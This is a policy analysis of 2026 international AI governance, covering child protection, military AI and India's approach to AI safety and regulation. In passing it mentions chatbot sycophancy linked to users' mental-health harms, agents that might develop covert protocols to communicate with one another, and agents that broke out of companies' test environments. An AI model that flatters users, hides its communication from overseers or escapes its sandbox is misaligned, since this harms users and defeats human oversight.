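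The same article is more practical about deploying AI in public services, which it connects with procurement reform, accountability and incident management. Procurement matters a great deal for countries that import AI, because even without a treaty, a ministry can demand test results and a right to switch suppliers before it signs a contract. Small buyers have less bargaining power, however, and the largest developers may offer them only standard terms.

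### Six parts that can be checked

Governments name testing before use more often than any other part of responsible deployment. In the welfare case, an outsider would ask whether anyone had tried the system on real applications, in the applicants' own languages, before it began to affect payments. A developer's test for weapons knowledge would not answer that question. The General Assembly encourages states to test for risks before deployment, and recent texts on children and on military AI also call for testing. They are less clear about who should run the tests and whether a system that fails may still be used.

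Human oversight also appears in nearly every text. One can check whether an official has the time, information and authority to overrule the system, and how often officials do so. If one person approves several hundred automated refusals a day and never reverses any, the office's human oversight is only nominal.

Disclosure covers both telling applicants that AI played a part in a decision and telling the public or a regulator how the system works. Under the OECD Principles, people adversely affected by an AI system should get enough information to challenge its output. The EU AI Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026.

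Governments pay less attention to incident reporting. The OECD monitors AI incidents but has no separate principle on reporting them, while the General Assembly encourages ways for users and outsiders to report failures. Reporting matters because the deployer sees the failure, but often only the developer can correct it. Without reporting, the same model can fail in the same way in the next country that buys it. According to Tanner and colleagues, experts who met in July 2026 at the Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of private discussions, generally agreed that more data from real deployments is needed, but acknowledged structural and timing obstacles to collecting it.

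A remedy means reversing the wrong decision and, where necessary, paying for the damage. The General Assembly mentions "effective redress" but doesn't specify a court, a deadline or who pays. An applicant refused welfare in Kenya can't realistically sue a model developer in California. The local welfare office is the only practical body to pursue, which is a strong reason to give deployers their own duties even when the original mistake was in the model.

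The division of duties between developer and deployer gets the least attention in international texts. The EU's AI Act goes much further than most by listing separate duties for "providers", who put high-risk systems on the market, and "deployers", who use them. Deployers must, for example, follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to competent people. But in 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, so these duties do not yet apply.

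Governments thus agree most easily on the parts that describe good practice, and least on those that assign liability. This is partly due to self-interest, but also because liability belongs to national law and differs too much between countries for a two-page declaration to harmonise it.

### Protecting children

Governments come closest to a common position when the users are children. Nearly every state has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, so they already have a shared standard to start from. Few politicians would argue that a ten-year-old should judge the risks of a chatbot alone. The Scientific Panel also documented links between severe mental health problems and chatbot sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

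G7 leaders held a working lunch called "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption" at their Évian summit on 17 June 2026, according to the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank. Two of the three adjectives in that title, "rapid" and "efficient", are about getting AI into use faster. Over lunch, the leaders discussed regulation, networks and infrastructure with business executives. Executives from Meta, Salesforce and the French company Mistral attended the summit, as did the heads of the leading AI developers.

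On AI in general, the G7 leaders mostly asked their officials for further study. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Neither step requires a company or ministry to test a system before using it.

The G7's call for a safer digital space for minors, one of nine declarations from Évian, was more specific. Its commitments include safety by design, which means building protections into a product from the start. The leaders wanted AI systems to suit the user's age, for example by adapting a chatbot's language for children. They also wanted coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

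France let the guest countries choose which declarations to support. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) reports that all of them endorsed the declaration on young people, while support for the others varied. Tanner and colleagues list the guests as India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. India therefore endorsed the declaration on young people, although it is not among the partners named in the G7's statement on growth. Its prime minister also spoke about AI at the summit.

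The United States also accepted the text, despite its objections to regulating AI. This may be partly because the text commits the G7 to moving from isolated national rules towards a harmonised framework among advanced economies. Governments that favour strict rules can see this as a common minimum, while the United States can see it as a way to spare American companies a different set of rules in every market. These interpretations would conflict as soon as someone proposed a binding age limit or a compulsory test.

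In July, on the margins of the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, France, Spain and Kenya launched the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) lists 18 founding states: Austria, Brazil, Bulgaria, Canada, the Czech Republic, El Salvador, Estonia, France, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Luxembourg, Malta, Morocco, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain. India, the United States, China and Britain are not on the list. France's ambassador for digital affairs, Clara Chappaz, warned of emotional dependence, inappropriate content and effects on children's cognitive development.

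The coalition's founding declaration goes further than the usual promise to protect young users. Its members want to treat children as rights holders whose views should influence how companies build AI (UN News, 2026). That moves part of the responsibility from the school or parent who deploys a chatbot to the company that designs it. However, few member countries have large AI developers, so they would need those companies' cooperation or a law that applies to them.

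The broadest agreement, the Children First Declaration, came in Paris on 10 November 2026, at the Child Summit of the Paris Peace Forum. According to ABC Color's *Más de 50 países se comprometen a situar derechos de infancia* (2026), more than 50 countries joined, including Spain, Mexico, Brazil, Costa Rica and Honduras, along with five international organisations and about twenty NGOs, foundations and companies. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) names the United Arab Emirates as a signatory, apparently of the same declaration.

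The text governments signed is broader than that headline suggests. The Paris Peace Forum's *Children First Declaration* (2026) begins with child mortality, hunger, displacement and the importance of a child's first thousand days. It lists unsafe digital environments among many other threats, and its approach is "country-led", meaning national governments decide how to put it into practice. The number of signatories is good evidence that governments want to be seen putting children first, but weaker evidence that they agree on how to test chatbots.

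A separate document for companies, the *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children, 2026), addressed testing more directly. The Élysée published the charter, which has sections on common principles and independent research, and annexes on research methods and the communication of results. Shortly before the forum, Aristegui Noticias' *Macron sitúa la protección de menores ante la IA* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic planned to sign it. French officials expected the companies to help pay for research, share data and support independent researchers.

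OpenAI did sign, and pledged $2 million. Its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* says that research teams will control their own conclusions and that findings will be published even if negative or inconclusive. These are useful safeguards, since companies that fund research often influence what gets published.

| Text | Who joined | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 call for a safer digital space for minors, June 2026 | G7 leaders and all partner countries | Safety by design, age-appropriate AI, action against AI-generated abuse images | Tanner and colleagues; Chatham House |
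| Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI, July 2026 | 18 founding states and several UN agencies | Safe, secure and rights-respecting AI for children | French Foreign Ministry |
| Children First Declaration, November 2026 | More than 50 countries, with international organisations, NGOs and companies | Children's rights and welfare in general, including protection from AI | ABC Color; Paris Peace Forum |
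| Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children, November 2026 | Companies, including OpenAI | Shared principles and a programme of independent research | OpenAI; Élysée |

The French presidency made a larger claim for the day's results, reporting in *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (Élysée, 2026) that participants committed to ensuring that AI tools intended for children are tested and evaluated beforehand. A research programme can develop such tests, but it does not by itself keep untested products off the market. A rule limited to tools "intended" for children would also miss the general chatbots that companies designed for adults but many children use.

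Campaigners want governments to close this gap. 5Rights Foundation's *100 organisations call for mandatory safety testing of AI used by children* calls for meaningful penalties and for precertification, which would make companies show that systems affecting children are safe before selling them. "Affecting children" is a much wider test than "intended for children" and would cover most popular chatbots.

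Companies could object that nobody yet knows how to measure a chatbot's effect on a child's development, so certifying one as safe would go beyond the evidence. This is a serious objection to a broad certificate of safety, and also the best argument for the Paris research programme. It is weaker against specific tests, because a company can already check whether its model produces sexual content for a user who says she is twelve, or encourages her to hide a conversation from her parents.

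Any rule for children also depends on knowing who is a child. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* lists children's privacy and age checks among the common themes of child-rights guidance on AI, with age checks only "where necessary and proportionate". A strict check may require every adult to prove their age. Governments generally agree on protecting children, but they have not resolved the familiar argument about privacy that age checks raise.

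### Military use

The state itself deploys military AI, and no outside regulator can order an army to withdraw a system. Armed forces also commission much of their own technology, so the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover development as well as use. The outcome document by REAIM (2026) refers to the "responsible design, development, testing, deployment, and use" of military AI and calls for help to countries that lack the means to write their own policies.

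The first summit, in The Hague in 2023, produced a Call to Action that more than 50 countries endorsed. More than 60 backed the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 summit in Seoul, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school. Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its text, Pathways to Action, on the day.

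More countries followed. RSIS counted 40 by late February, and *A Coruña Declaration*, a Spanish Foreign Ministry page, lists 45. The 45 include most EU members, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Turkey, Ukraine, Kenya, Ghana, Senegal, Morocco and Pakistan, but not the United States, China or India. The declaration was the first REAIM outcome document that neither the United States nor China supported.

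Its 20 principles are modest. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, countries affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training for personnel. They would also share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security". This exception lets each government decide what to share, so even willing signatories would find it hard to check on one another.

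The low number of signatures may have had little to do with these principles. Attendees and delegates cited in a Reuters report, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), said that tensions between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The United States had also backed the 2024 text, which was similar in spirit, so its decision not to sign in 2026 seems to reflect a change of policy in Washington more than an objection to testing weapons.

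American policy has since raised the question of who may set limits on military use. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 lists "assurance" and "accountability" among its four pillars. Tanner and colleagues report that it also tells agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. Governments often want developers to foresee and prevent misuse by civilian customers, but here the government is the customer and wants to decide for itself how the products are used. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country defends itself. But if the developer knows that its model is unreliable at identifying targets, limiting its use may be the responsible course, and the threat of losing a contract discourages that.

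### India and the United Nations on military AI

Countries that stayed out of the REAIM text can still take part in the UN's separate work on military AI. In December 2024, the General Assembly affirmed in resolution 79/239 that international law applies to military AI throughout a system's life, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A resolution a year later called for informal exchanges, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. India supported the first resolution and co-sponsored the exchanges.

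India set out its position at the UN Security Council in September 2025. In the speech *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’* (George, 2025), Sibi George, a senior foreign ministry official, said that military AI poses ethical, legal and security challenges and that India is committed to using it responsibly. George supported collective efforts to "appropriately regulate" its development, deployment and use, but said that governments should avoid "stigmatisation of technologies" and must not restrict access for development purposes.

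The concern about stigma has a basis, because the same AI model can sort satellite images for farmers or for artillery. India has also long dealt with export controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses. A broad campaign against "military AI" could easily lead to new barriers for civilian buyers. The argument is much weaker against limits on a particular weapon, such as one that chooses and attacks people without human approval, because banning that weapon would not prevent anyone from buying a model for a hospital.

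In December 2023, India, Russia, Belarus and Mali were the only countries to vote against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. India argued that the subject belonged under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms whose members were already discussing it, and that a parallel process would duplicate their work. George made a related point in 2025, asking for disarmament talks in "appropriate forums" that are inclusive and transparent.

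This helps explain why India could support resolution 79/239 and oppose the one on autonomous weapons, although both came from the same General Assembly. Autonomous weapons already had an established forum in the weapons convention, while military AI in general had none. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a new rule. Insisting on that forum therefore protects India, and every other military power, from rules it has not accepted.

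The preference for UN forums may also be why India did not endorse the text from A Coruña, which came from a summit outside the UN. India's rivalry with Pakistan complicates this explanation. George told the Council that "a country in our neighbourhood" had sponsored terrorism for decades, and added that responsible conduct applies to all areas of state policy. George evidently meant Pakistan, which later endorsed the REAIM text. For India, then, a state's promise to use AI responsibly is worth little if its wider conduct is not responsible, and a declaration about AI alone does not cover that conduct.

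At home, India relies on its own evaluation framework for trustworthy AI in defence. Kamaljeet Sehrawat, a member of parliament who spoke for India in the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026, said the framework's principles include reliability, safety and transparency, according to IANS's *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation* (2026). Engineers can test reliability and safety, so the framework could be more useful than another signature on a voluntary text. Its value depends on who does the evaluation and what happens after a bad result. Neither George nor Sehrawat said whether the armed forces may use a system that fails.

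## How India defines safe AI and what it asks of other governments

India's fullest account of safe AI for civilian use is the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released in November 2025. A committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote them after the ministry received more than 2,500 comments on an earlier draft. The guidelines are not binding, but Indian ministers cite them when explaining the country's position abroad.

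### Harm in Indian conditions

The committee started from seven principles, or sutras, which it adapted from a central bank report on AI in finance. They are trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, systems that users can understand, and "Safety, Resilience & Sustainability". Under the last, the committee asks for systems that can withstand shocks, detect anomalies and give early warnings, and for smaller models that use fewer resources.

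The committee's principle of "innovation over restraint" puts responsible innovation ahead of "cautionary restraint" only when all other things are equal, so a regulator with good evidence of a serious danger could still act. The principle has more force where evidence is thin, as it often is with frontier models, because those who want restraint must first make the case for it.

The guidelines sort the risks of AI into six categories:

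| Risk | The committee's examples |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Deepfakes, poisoned training data, attacks on critical infrastructure |
| Bias and discrimination | Inaccurate data that costs someone a job |
| Transparency failures | Use of personal data to develop a system without consent |
| Systemic risks | Disruption of AI supply through market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation |
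| Loss of control | AI systems that disrupt public order and safety |
| National security | Disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons |

India's definition of safety is broad and close to the UN General Assembly's. It would cover deepfakes used for fraud, welfare systems that fail to handle people's languages, and frontier models that enter outside systems. It also includes the danger that a country may lose its supply of AI because a few companies or states control it. British and American testers do not look for this danger.

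India accepts that loss of control is a risk, but the committee gave most weight to harms that people in India already suffer. It wanted risk assessment to rest on "empirical evidence of harm" and told regulators to prioritize "real and present harm" and threats to life or livelihood. To gather that evidence, it proposed a national database of AI incidents where companies could report failures without fear of penalties.

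Developers abroad could easily miss some of these harms because they would have little reason to test for them. Indian law forbids using prenatal tests to select a child's sex, for example, and the committee warned that a model that analyses radiology images could help people break that law by revealing the sex of a foetus. The committee also pointed out that developers need datasets that represent Indians to check whether a system is fair to them, and it wanted the government to make such datasets available.

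The guidelines give special attention to children and women. The committee worried about recommendation systems that keep children watching at the expense of their well-being, and it thought India could lead in building technical protections for them. It noted that women suffer most from sexual deepfakes and called for immediate action on deepfakes in general.

A framework that depends on evidence of past harm works well for deepfakes and biased hiring, where victims can complain and researchers can count cases, but badly for rare disasters, which leave no record until they happen. The committee tried to make up for this with foresight research and scenario planning, and it discussed AI agents that might develop "covert protocols" for communicating with one another. It recommended human approval at critical decision points, audit trails, and automatic circuit breakers where a system acts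 too fast for people to supervise, as in high-speed trading. These measures suit a bank or a power company that uses AI, but they would do little about a model that breaks out of its developer's test environment in another country, which is how several of the incidents of 2026 began.

### Why the committee saw no need for an AI law

In November 2025 the committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". It argued that existing laws already covered most of the harms. Using a deepfake to impersonate someone breaks the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code. A company that trains a model on personal data without consent falls under the data protection act of 2023. India would regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, so the central bank would deal with AI in lending and the medical authorities with AI in hospitals.

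The premise holds for harms that resemble older ones but is weaker on who is liable. The Information Technology Act protects "intermediaries", a category that includes search engines and cyber cafes, from liability for other people's content, provided they don't select or modify it. A chatbot generates its own content, so the committee doubted that this protection would apply. It asked for amendments to settle the matter and favoured a graded system, in which liability depends on what each company did, how great the risk was and whether the company took reasonable care. This is more precise than most international texts on responsible deployment, although the committee did not say how a court should divide liability between a foreign developer and an Indian hospital.

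For new risks, the committee relied on voluntary measures such as transparency reports, outside audits and certificates. It said regulators could later make some of these mandatory, but should avoid licences and compulsory approvals unless necessary. The guidelines also favour what Indian officials call a "techno-legal" approach, which builds legal requirements into software. In one Indian data-sharing system, a digital token records a person's consent, and their data can be shared only with that consent. The committee acknowledged that such a system has little influence over what a model does once trained.

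### The MANAV vision

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, presented a shorter version of the country's position at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He used *Manav*, the Hindi word for "human", as an acronym for its five parts. PMINDIA's *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), on the prime minister's official website, lists them as moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate systems.

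None of the letters stands for safety. The nearest equivalents are "robust oversight", which Modi included under accountable governance, and the demand that AI be "lawful and verifiable". National sovereignty has the clearest consequences for other countries, because Modi explained it as the principle that data belongs to those who generate it. If applied, this principle would give India a say over how foreign companies train models on Indian data. Modi did not say how India would enforce it.

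Modi also made more practical requests in the same speech. He wanted global standards for marking AI-generated content and compared authenticity labels to nutrition labels on food. He asked for AI that is "child-safe and family-guided", like a school syllabus. He also criticised countries and companies that develop AI in secret, and argued that when developers share their code, "millions of young minds" can make it "safer and better".

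The argument for openness is familiar from ordinary software, where outsiders often find flaws that the developers missed. It is less convincing for powerful AI models, because outsiders who can study a published model can also remove its safeguards. Open models also help India in a way unrelated to safety, by making Indian companies less dependent on foreign suppliers.

Modi said that some people see fear in AI and others see fortune, and declared that India "does not see fear in AI". Earlier in the speech, though, he had compared AI to nuclear power, which has proved both destructive and beneficial. His optimism fits the purpose of the summit. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, observed that India used the event to stress what AI could do for public services, farming, health care and education, while debates in some richer countries centre on frontier models and strategic competition.

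### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), it would use a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities, research institutes and companies join a central body and take on projects. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that also pays for computing power and Indian AI models, so the same programme promotes AI and examines its risks.

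The Ravindran committee said the institute should test AI systems, draft standards, advise regulators, train officials, forecast the effects of AI on work and competition, and represent India in the international network of such institutes. It also recommended a dedicated secretariat and "adequate resources", which suggests that the institute's administrative support and resources were insufficient at the time. The institute's existing projects covered subjects such as bias, privacy and how to make a model forget data. These fit India's broad definition of safety but differ considerably from the British institute's pre-release tests of what frontier models can do.

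In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute as working to build safety, security and trust, with tools and frameworks still under development. A Hindustan Times opinion article of 1 October, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), is more critical. Its title implies that the existing body does not count, and it warns that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world.

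Ravindran, who chaired the committee that designed India's framework, is among those who want the country to do more. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) praises the guidelines but says that India still needs "an operational layer of experts" whose main job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect AI systems. Given his role, this is strong evidence that the institute does not yet do this work on the scale he thinks necessary. The shortfall also weakens India's position abroad, because a government that asks for common testing methods will have more influence over them if its own experts have run the tests.

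### The New Delhi Declaration

Governments and companies met in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 21 February 2026. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment collection, Singh describes how the summits' subject widened after Bletchley until the Indian hosts made the "real-world impact" of AI the central focus.

The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact has seven pillars, which the hosts called *chakras*. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) and The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) between them name their subjects:

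- democratising AI resources, such as computing power and data
- economic growth and social good
- secure and trusted AI
- AI for science
- access for social empowerment
- human capital, meaning education and skills
- efficient and resilient AI systems, including their use of energy

The New Delhi declaration addresses safety mainly under "secure and trusted AI", one of its seven pillars. None of the pillars is about frontier models, and the declaration has nothing like Bletchley's safety testing programme or Seoul's promise of shared risk thresholds. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration's content as voluntary principles on development, access, trust and cooperation.

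The word "frontier" appears in the title of a separate text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which companies joined voluntarily. Its Seoul counterpart had "Safety" in the title instead of "Impact". Companies make two promises in the New Delhi text. They will work together to produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity, and they will help develop tests of how well AI works in under-represented languages and cultures. Both promises are useful, and the language tests address a weakness of Western safety research, but neither promise deals with weapons, hacking or loss of control.

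*Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a government blog post from NeGD, describes a summit side session where ministers, officials from international bodies and safety experts discussed frontier safety. They wanted developing countries to act together on safety standards so that these countries would not simply have to accept standards set by others. The post carries a disclaimer that it is not official policy, and the summit's main political outcome did not include the idea.

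The United States, China and every other member of the G7 endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). This was a diplomatic success for India, made easier because the text is voluntary and refers to "respecting national sovereignty", so no government had to change anything to sign. Fortune called the week "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment.

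Reports differ on how many countries signed. The revised draft sent to EU delegations before the summit, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), left the number of countries blank. When the declaration came out on 21 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Many headlines reported this as "88 countries". More governments joined over the following days. Global Government Forum counted 89 countries and the EU in an article published on 24 February and updated two days later.

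The later figure of 91 refers to "countries and international organisations" in *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, a page on Vikaspedia, an Indian government information portal. Telangana Today's *Declaration on AI Impact* used the same wording by 24 February. Digital Watch's *AI adoption and jobs debated at India summit* shortened it to "ninety one countries", which is how the higher country count spread. The best count by 24 February 2026 is 89 countries and the two organisations from the first announcement, one of them the EU, which would reconcile the figures.

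### What India asked for between June and September 2026

Modi spoke to the G7 in Évian on 17 June, in the session on a "safe, rapid and efficient" rollout of AI. He made four suggestions, according to the text on PMINDIA. AI systems should be "safe-by-design", meaning that developers make safety a basic part of the design rather than adding it later. Countries should develop common standards, testing frameworks and regulatory sandboxes for deployment. They should cooperate against deepfakes, misinformation and cyber fraud, partly through watermarks and tools that authenticate content. The benefits of AI should reach all countries of the Global South.

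The prime minister's office published a summary of the speech, PMINDIA (2026), which has "regulatory guidelines" where the speech has "regulatory sandboxes". A guideline sets out how a company should behave, while a sandbox lets it try out a product under supervision with some rules relaxed. Modi almost certainly meant "sandboxes", which he also used in a post on X that day. Sandboxes also match the Ravindran committee's wish to give companies limited legal immunity in return for published test results.

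In addition to the four suggestions, Modi asked for access to frontier models that can help defend computer networks. He also spoke about children early in the speech, saying that values, design choices and governance determine whether an AI tutor is helpful or harmful. That puts much of the responsibility on developers, very few of which are Indian.

Two days later in New York, India's UN ambassador, Harish Parvathaneni, spoke to the co-chairs of the Scientific Panel. He asked the Panel not to concentrate only on risks, and to give "equal attention" to the ways developing countries can benefit from AI while they close gaps in skills, data and infrastructure. He also asked it to avoid "political negotiation or policy prescription".

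A scientific body should normally give a question as much attention as the evidence and the stakes justify, and the Panel could not do that if it had to divide its attention equally between AI's benefits and risks. If it found that a new kind of model was much more dangerous than governments had assumed, it would be strange to balance that finding with an equally long chapter on how AI can improve crop yields. The case for equal attention still has some merit. The Panel's mandate also covers opportunities, most evidence about the benefits of AI comes from companies that sell it, and a health ministry in a poor country could use an impartial judgement of what works.

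India's two requests to the Panel also conflict with each other. An expert who identifies "pathways" to the benefits of AI, as Parvathaneni put it, will soon be recommending policies, such as data centres, training programmes or particular kinds of public spending. In practice, a rule against prescription is easier to invoke against advice a government dislikes, such as a recommendation to license frontier models.

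At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva on 7 July, India was represented by Kirti Vardhan Singh, its minister of state for external affairs. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that Singh named three foundations of responsible governance: human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse. He said that countries of the Global South must close their "glaring capacity gaps" before they can take a meaningful part in governing AI. Singh insisted that the discussion belongs at the UN and called the Dialogue "a deciding forum". The Dialogue cannot make rules, so the phrase expressed an aspiration. Singh may also have been signalling that India would like the UN to do more than talk, although he did not propose any new powers for it.

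The external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, shifted the emphasis again at the General Assembly in September, when he defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" through its own models and deployment strategies, according to Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. He also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South. In the same debate, Turkey's president called for a UN convention on AI, and the prime minister of Barbados wanted rules that every state had helped to write. The passage Jahangir and Hendrix chose from Jaishankar's speech defends governments' freedom to act and doesn't mention anything they should agree to stop doing.

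### Access for everyone or for democracies

At Évian, Modi said that access to important AI technologies should be "broad and inclusive". He then said that "democratic nations" should have access to such models to protect critical infrastructure and deal with cyber threats. The two requests are hard to combine because many countries of the Global South, and several of India's partners in BRICS, are not democracies.

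Modi's own argument supports the wider version, because it applies to autocracies as well as democracies. He said that no country can be truly secure in cyberspace unless all countries are. If that is true, an undefended hospital network in an autocracy is a danger to everyone, since criminals can use it to launch attacks elsewhere.

The two sentences can be reconciled. Modi never said that *only* democracies should have access, so he may have been describing a first step. Alternatively, a small group could hold the frontier models that find software flaws and share the resulting patches with everyone. These models can help people attack as well as defend, which is a reason to restrict who may use them, but the patches can be shared without much risk. India did not propose this arrangement, however, and it would leave most developing countries as recipients of protection that others provide,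 which is the position Indian diplomats say they want to end.

A simpler explanation is that India was addressing G7 leaders who were discussing a "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced American models. As a large democracy outside the G7, India had good reason to suggest a test it would pass. No such test appears in the IANS report of Singh's speech in Geneva three weeks later.

India was also directly seeking access to Anthropic's AI model in the same weeks. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the technology ministry, said India was talking to the United States about joining Project Glasswing, a programme in which Anthropic and large American companies work to secure critical software. India wanted to "stress-test" its own digital systems. Krishnan said existing models could already do about 60 to 70 per cent of the work, according to Prokerala's *India in talks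 with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026).

By the autumn India had at least part of what it wanted. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that the government's cybersecurity agency was running controlled tests with the restricted model, using limited data in an isolated environment. This shows that India's security argument was persuasive, or at least that an arrangement was possible. However, the access came through a private arrangement with one company and did nothing for the countries of the Global South, on whose behalf India asks for broad access. India also has less reason to press their case now that its own need is partly met.

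### Common standards and national choice

India wants common global standards for AI and the freedom for each nation to shape its own AI ecosystem. Modi offered civil aviation and shipping as models. In aviation, every country controls its own airspace and decides which airlines to license, but pilots, aircraft and airports everywhere follow shared technical rules. Under a similar arrangement for AI, governments could agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities or mark a synthetic video, and then decide for themselves whether to use AI in courts or schools.

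The comparison with aviation, though, seems to imply that an AI model should need a certificate before it goes into use, which is more than India's government has so far accepted. Aviation is one of the most heavily licensed industries in the world. An airliner may not carry passengers without a certificate of airworthiness, inspectors can ground it, and the common rules rest on a treaty. The Ravindran committee, by contrast, wanted regulators to avoid compulsory approvals where possible and to start with voluntary measures.

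AI models are also harder to keep out of a country than aircraft. A country can refuse to let an unsafe plane land, but it cannot easily block a model that anyone may download, or protect itself from a hacking agent that runs on a server abroad. National choice works well for decisions whose effects stay at home, such as which language a school chatbot should use. It works much less well for the development of frontier models, because other countries bear part of the risk. Jaishankar's formula covers development as well as deployment, so it would leave each country free to make the decisions that other countries have the best reason to object to.

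On 23 October 2026, Vaishnaw urged the countries with the world's three or four leading AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). A group that small could move quickly, and it would include the governments with power over most frontier developers. But it would leave out nearly all of the Global South, and only three months earlier Singh had called the UN the right place for the discussion. India might reply that a few countries could draft methods for the UN to adopt. That would be a sensible division of work, but no Indian minister has yet proposed it.

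### The move towards an Indian AI law

As late as 19 December 2025 the government told the upper house of parliament that it did not need a single law on AI at that stage. It was more willing to regulate deepfakes, and in February 2026 it amended its internet rules to require platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it. This is India's clearest binding rule on AI, and it addresses the harm that Indian ministers mention most. It is stricter than the voluntary guidelines, but it leaves platforms little time to check whether an official's order is justified.

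*Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported in April that a new government body, the Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group, would argue for a unified legal framework covering developers of language models and chatbots. By 3 July, Krishnan was saying publicly that "we may need to make a new law" because the threats had changed. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) quotes him as saying that he and his minister had always meant to look at regulation when the time was right, and that the time now appeared right.

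Later that month Krishnan said India needed a law with "a well-calibrated set of rules". It should set safeguards that AI platforms must follow without stifling innovation. He expected the work to take time because the law has to keep pace with the technology. According to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), the government intended to copy neither the EU's comprehensive act nor the lighter approach that the United States first took. Krishnan remarked that the loudest voice against regulation had been American, and that the United States was now restricting access to certain frontier models.

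The term "calibrated" is hard to disagree with but vague. It does not specify whether the rules would apply to developers or deployers. Indian experts disagreed on this in September, after AI agents had broken out of test environments at several companies.

Srinivas Padmanabhuni, of the AI testing company AiEnsured, wanted "an independent regulator with actual teeth" for frontier and high-risk systems. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), he argued that the regulator should be able to demand tests, investigate incidents, order repairs and delay releases, while simpler applications could remain under voluntary standards. He thought India needed this even before it builds frontier models, because foreign models may fail on Indian accents or treat people differently by caste or religion. A testing company would gain from compulsory tests, but his point about foreign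 models does not depend on this.

Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, took the other side in the same article. He described India as "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models" and thought a general AI law would burden start-ups that build on foreign systems. He would keep rules voluntary for those who make models but binding for those who use models in hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He would change his mind if an Indian laboratory began to train frontier models, or if a deployed system caused widespread harm.

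Mangalwedhe's division is attractive because India can enforce it. An Indian regulator can inspect an Indian bank much more easily than a laboratory in San Francisco. Its weakness is that a deployer often cannot repair someone else's model. The regulator that Padmanabhuni wants could at least keep untested models out of sensitive services, and India's market is large enough that some developers would submit to the tests. However, its powers would have little effect without skilled testers. Both men agree that India needs better independent testing, whatever it decides about the law.

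Ravindran and Joshi also went beyond the voluntary approach, asking for independent checks, rules that give different users different levels of access, and mandatory incident reporting. In the guidelines, Ravindran's committee had wanted companies to report incidents voluntarily and without penalties. A promise of no penalties encourages companies to report small failures honestly, but they have strong reasons to hide large ones, and only a legal duty gives the government a remedy when they do.

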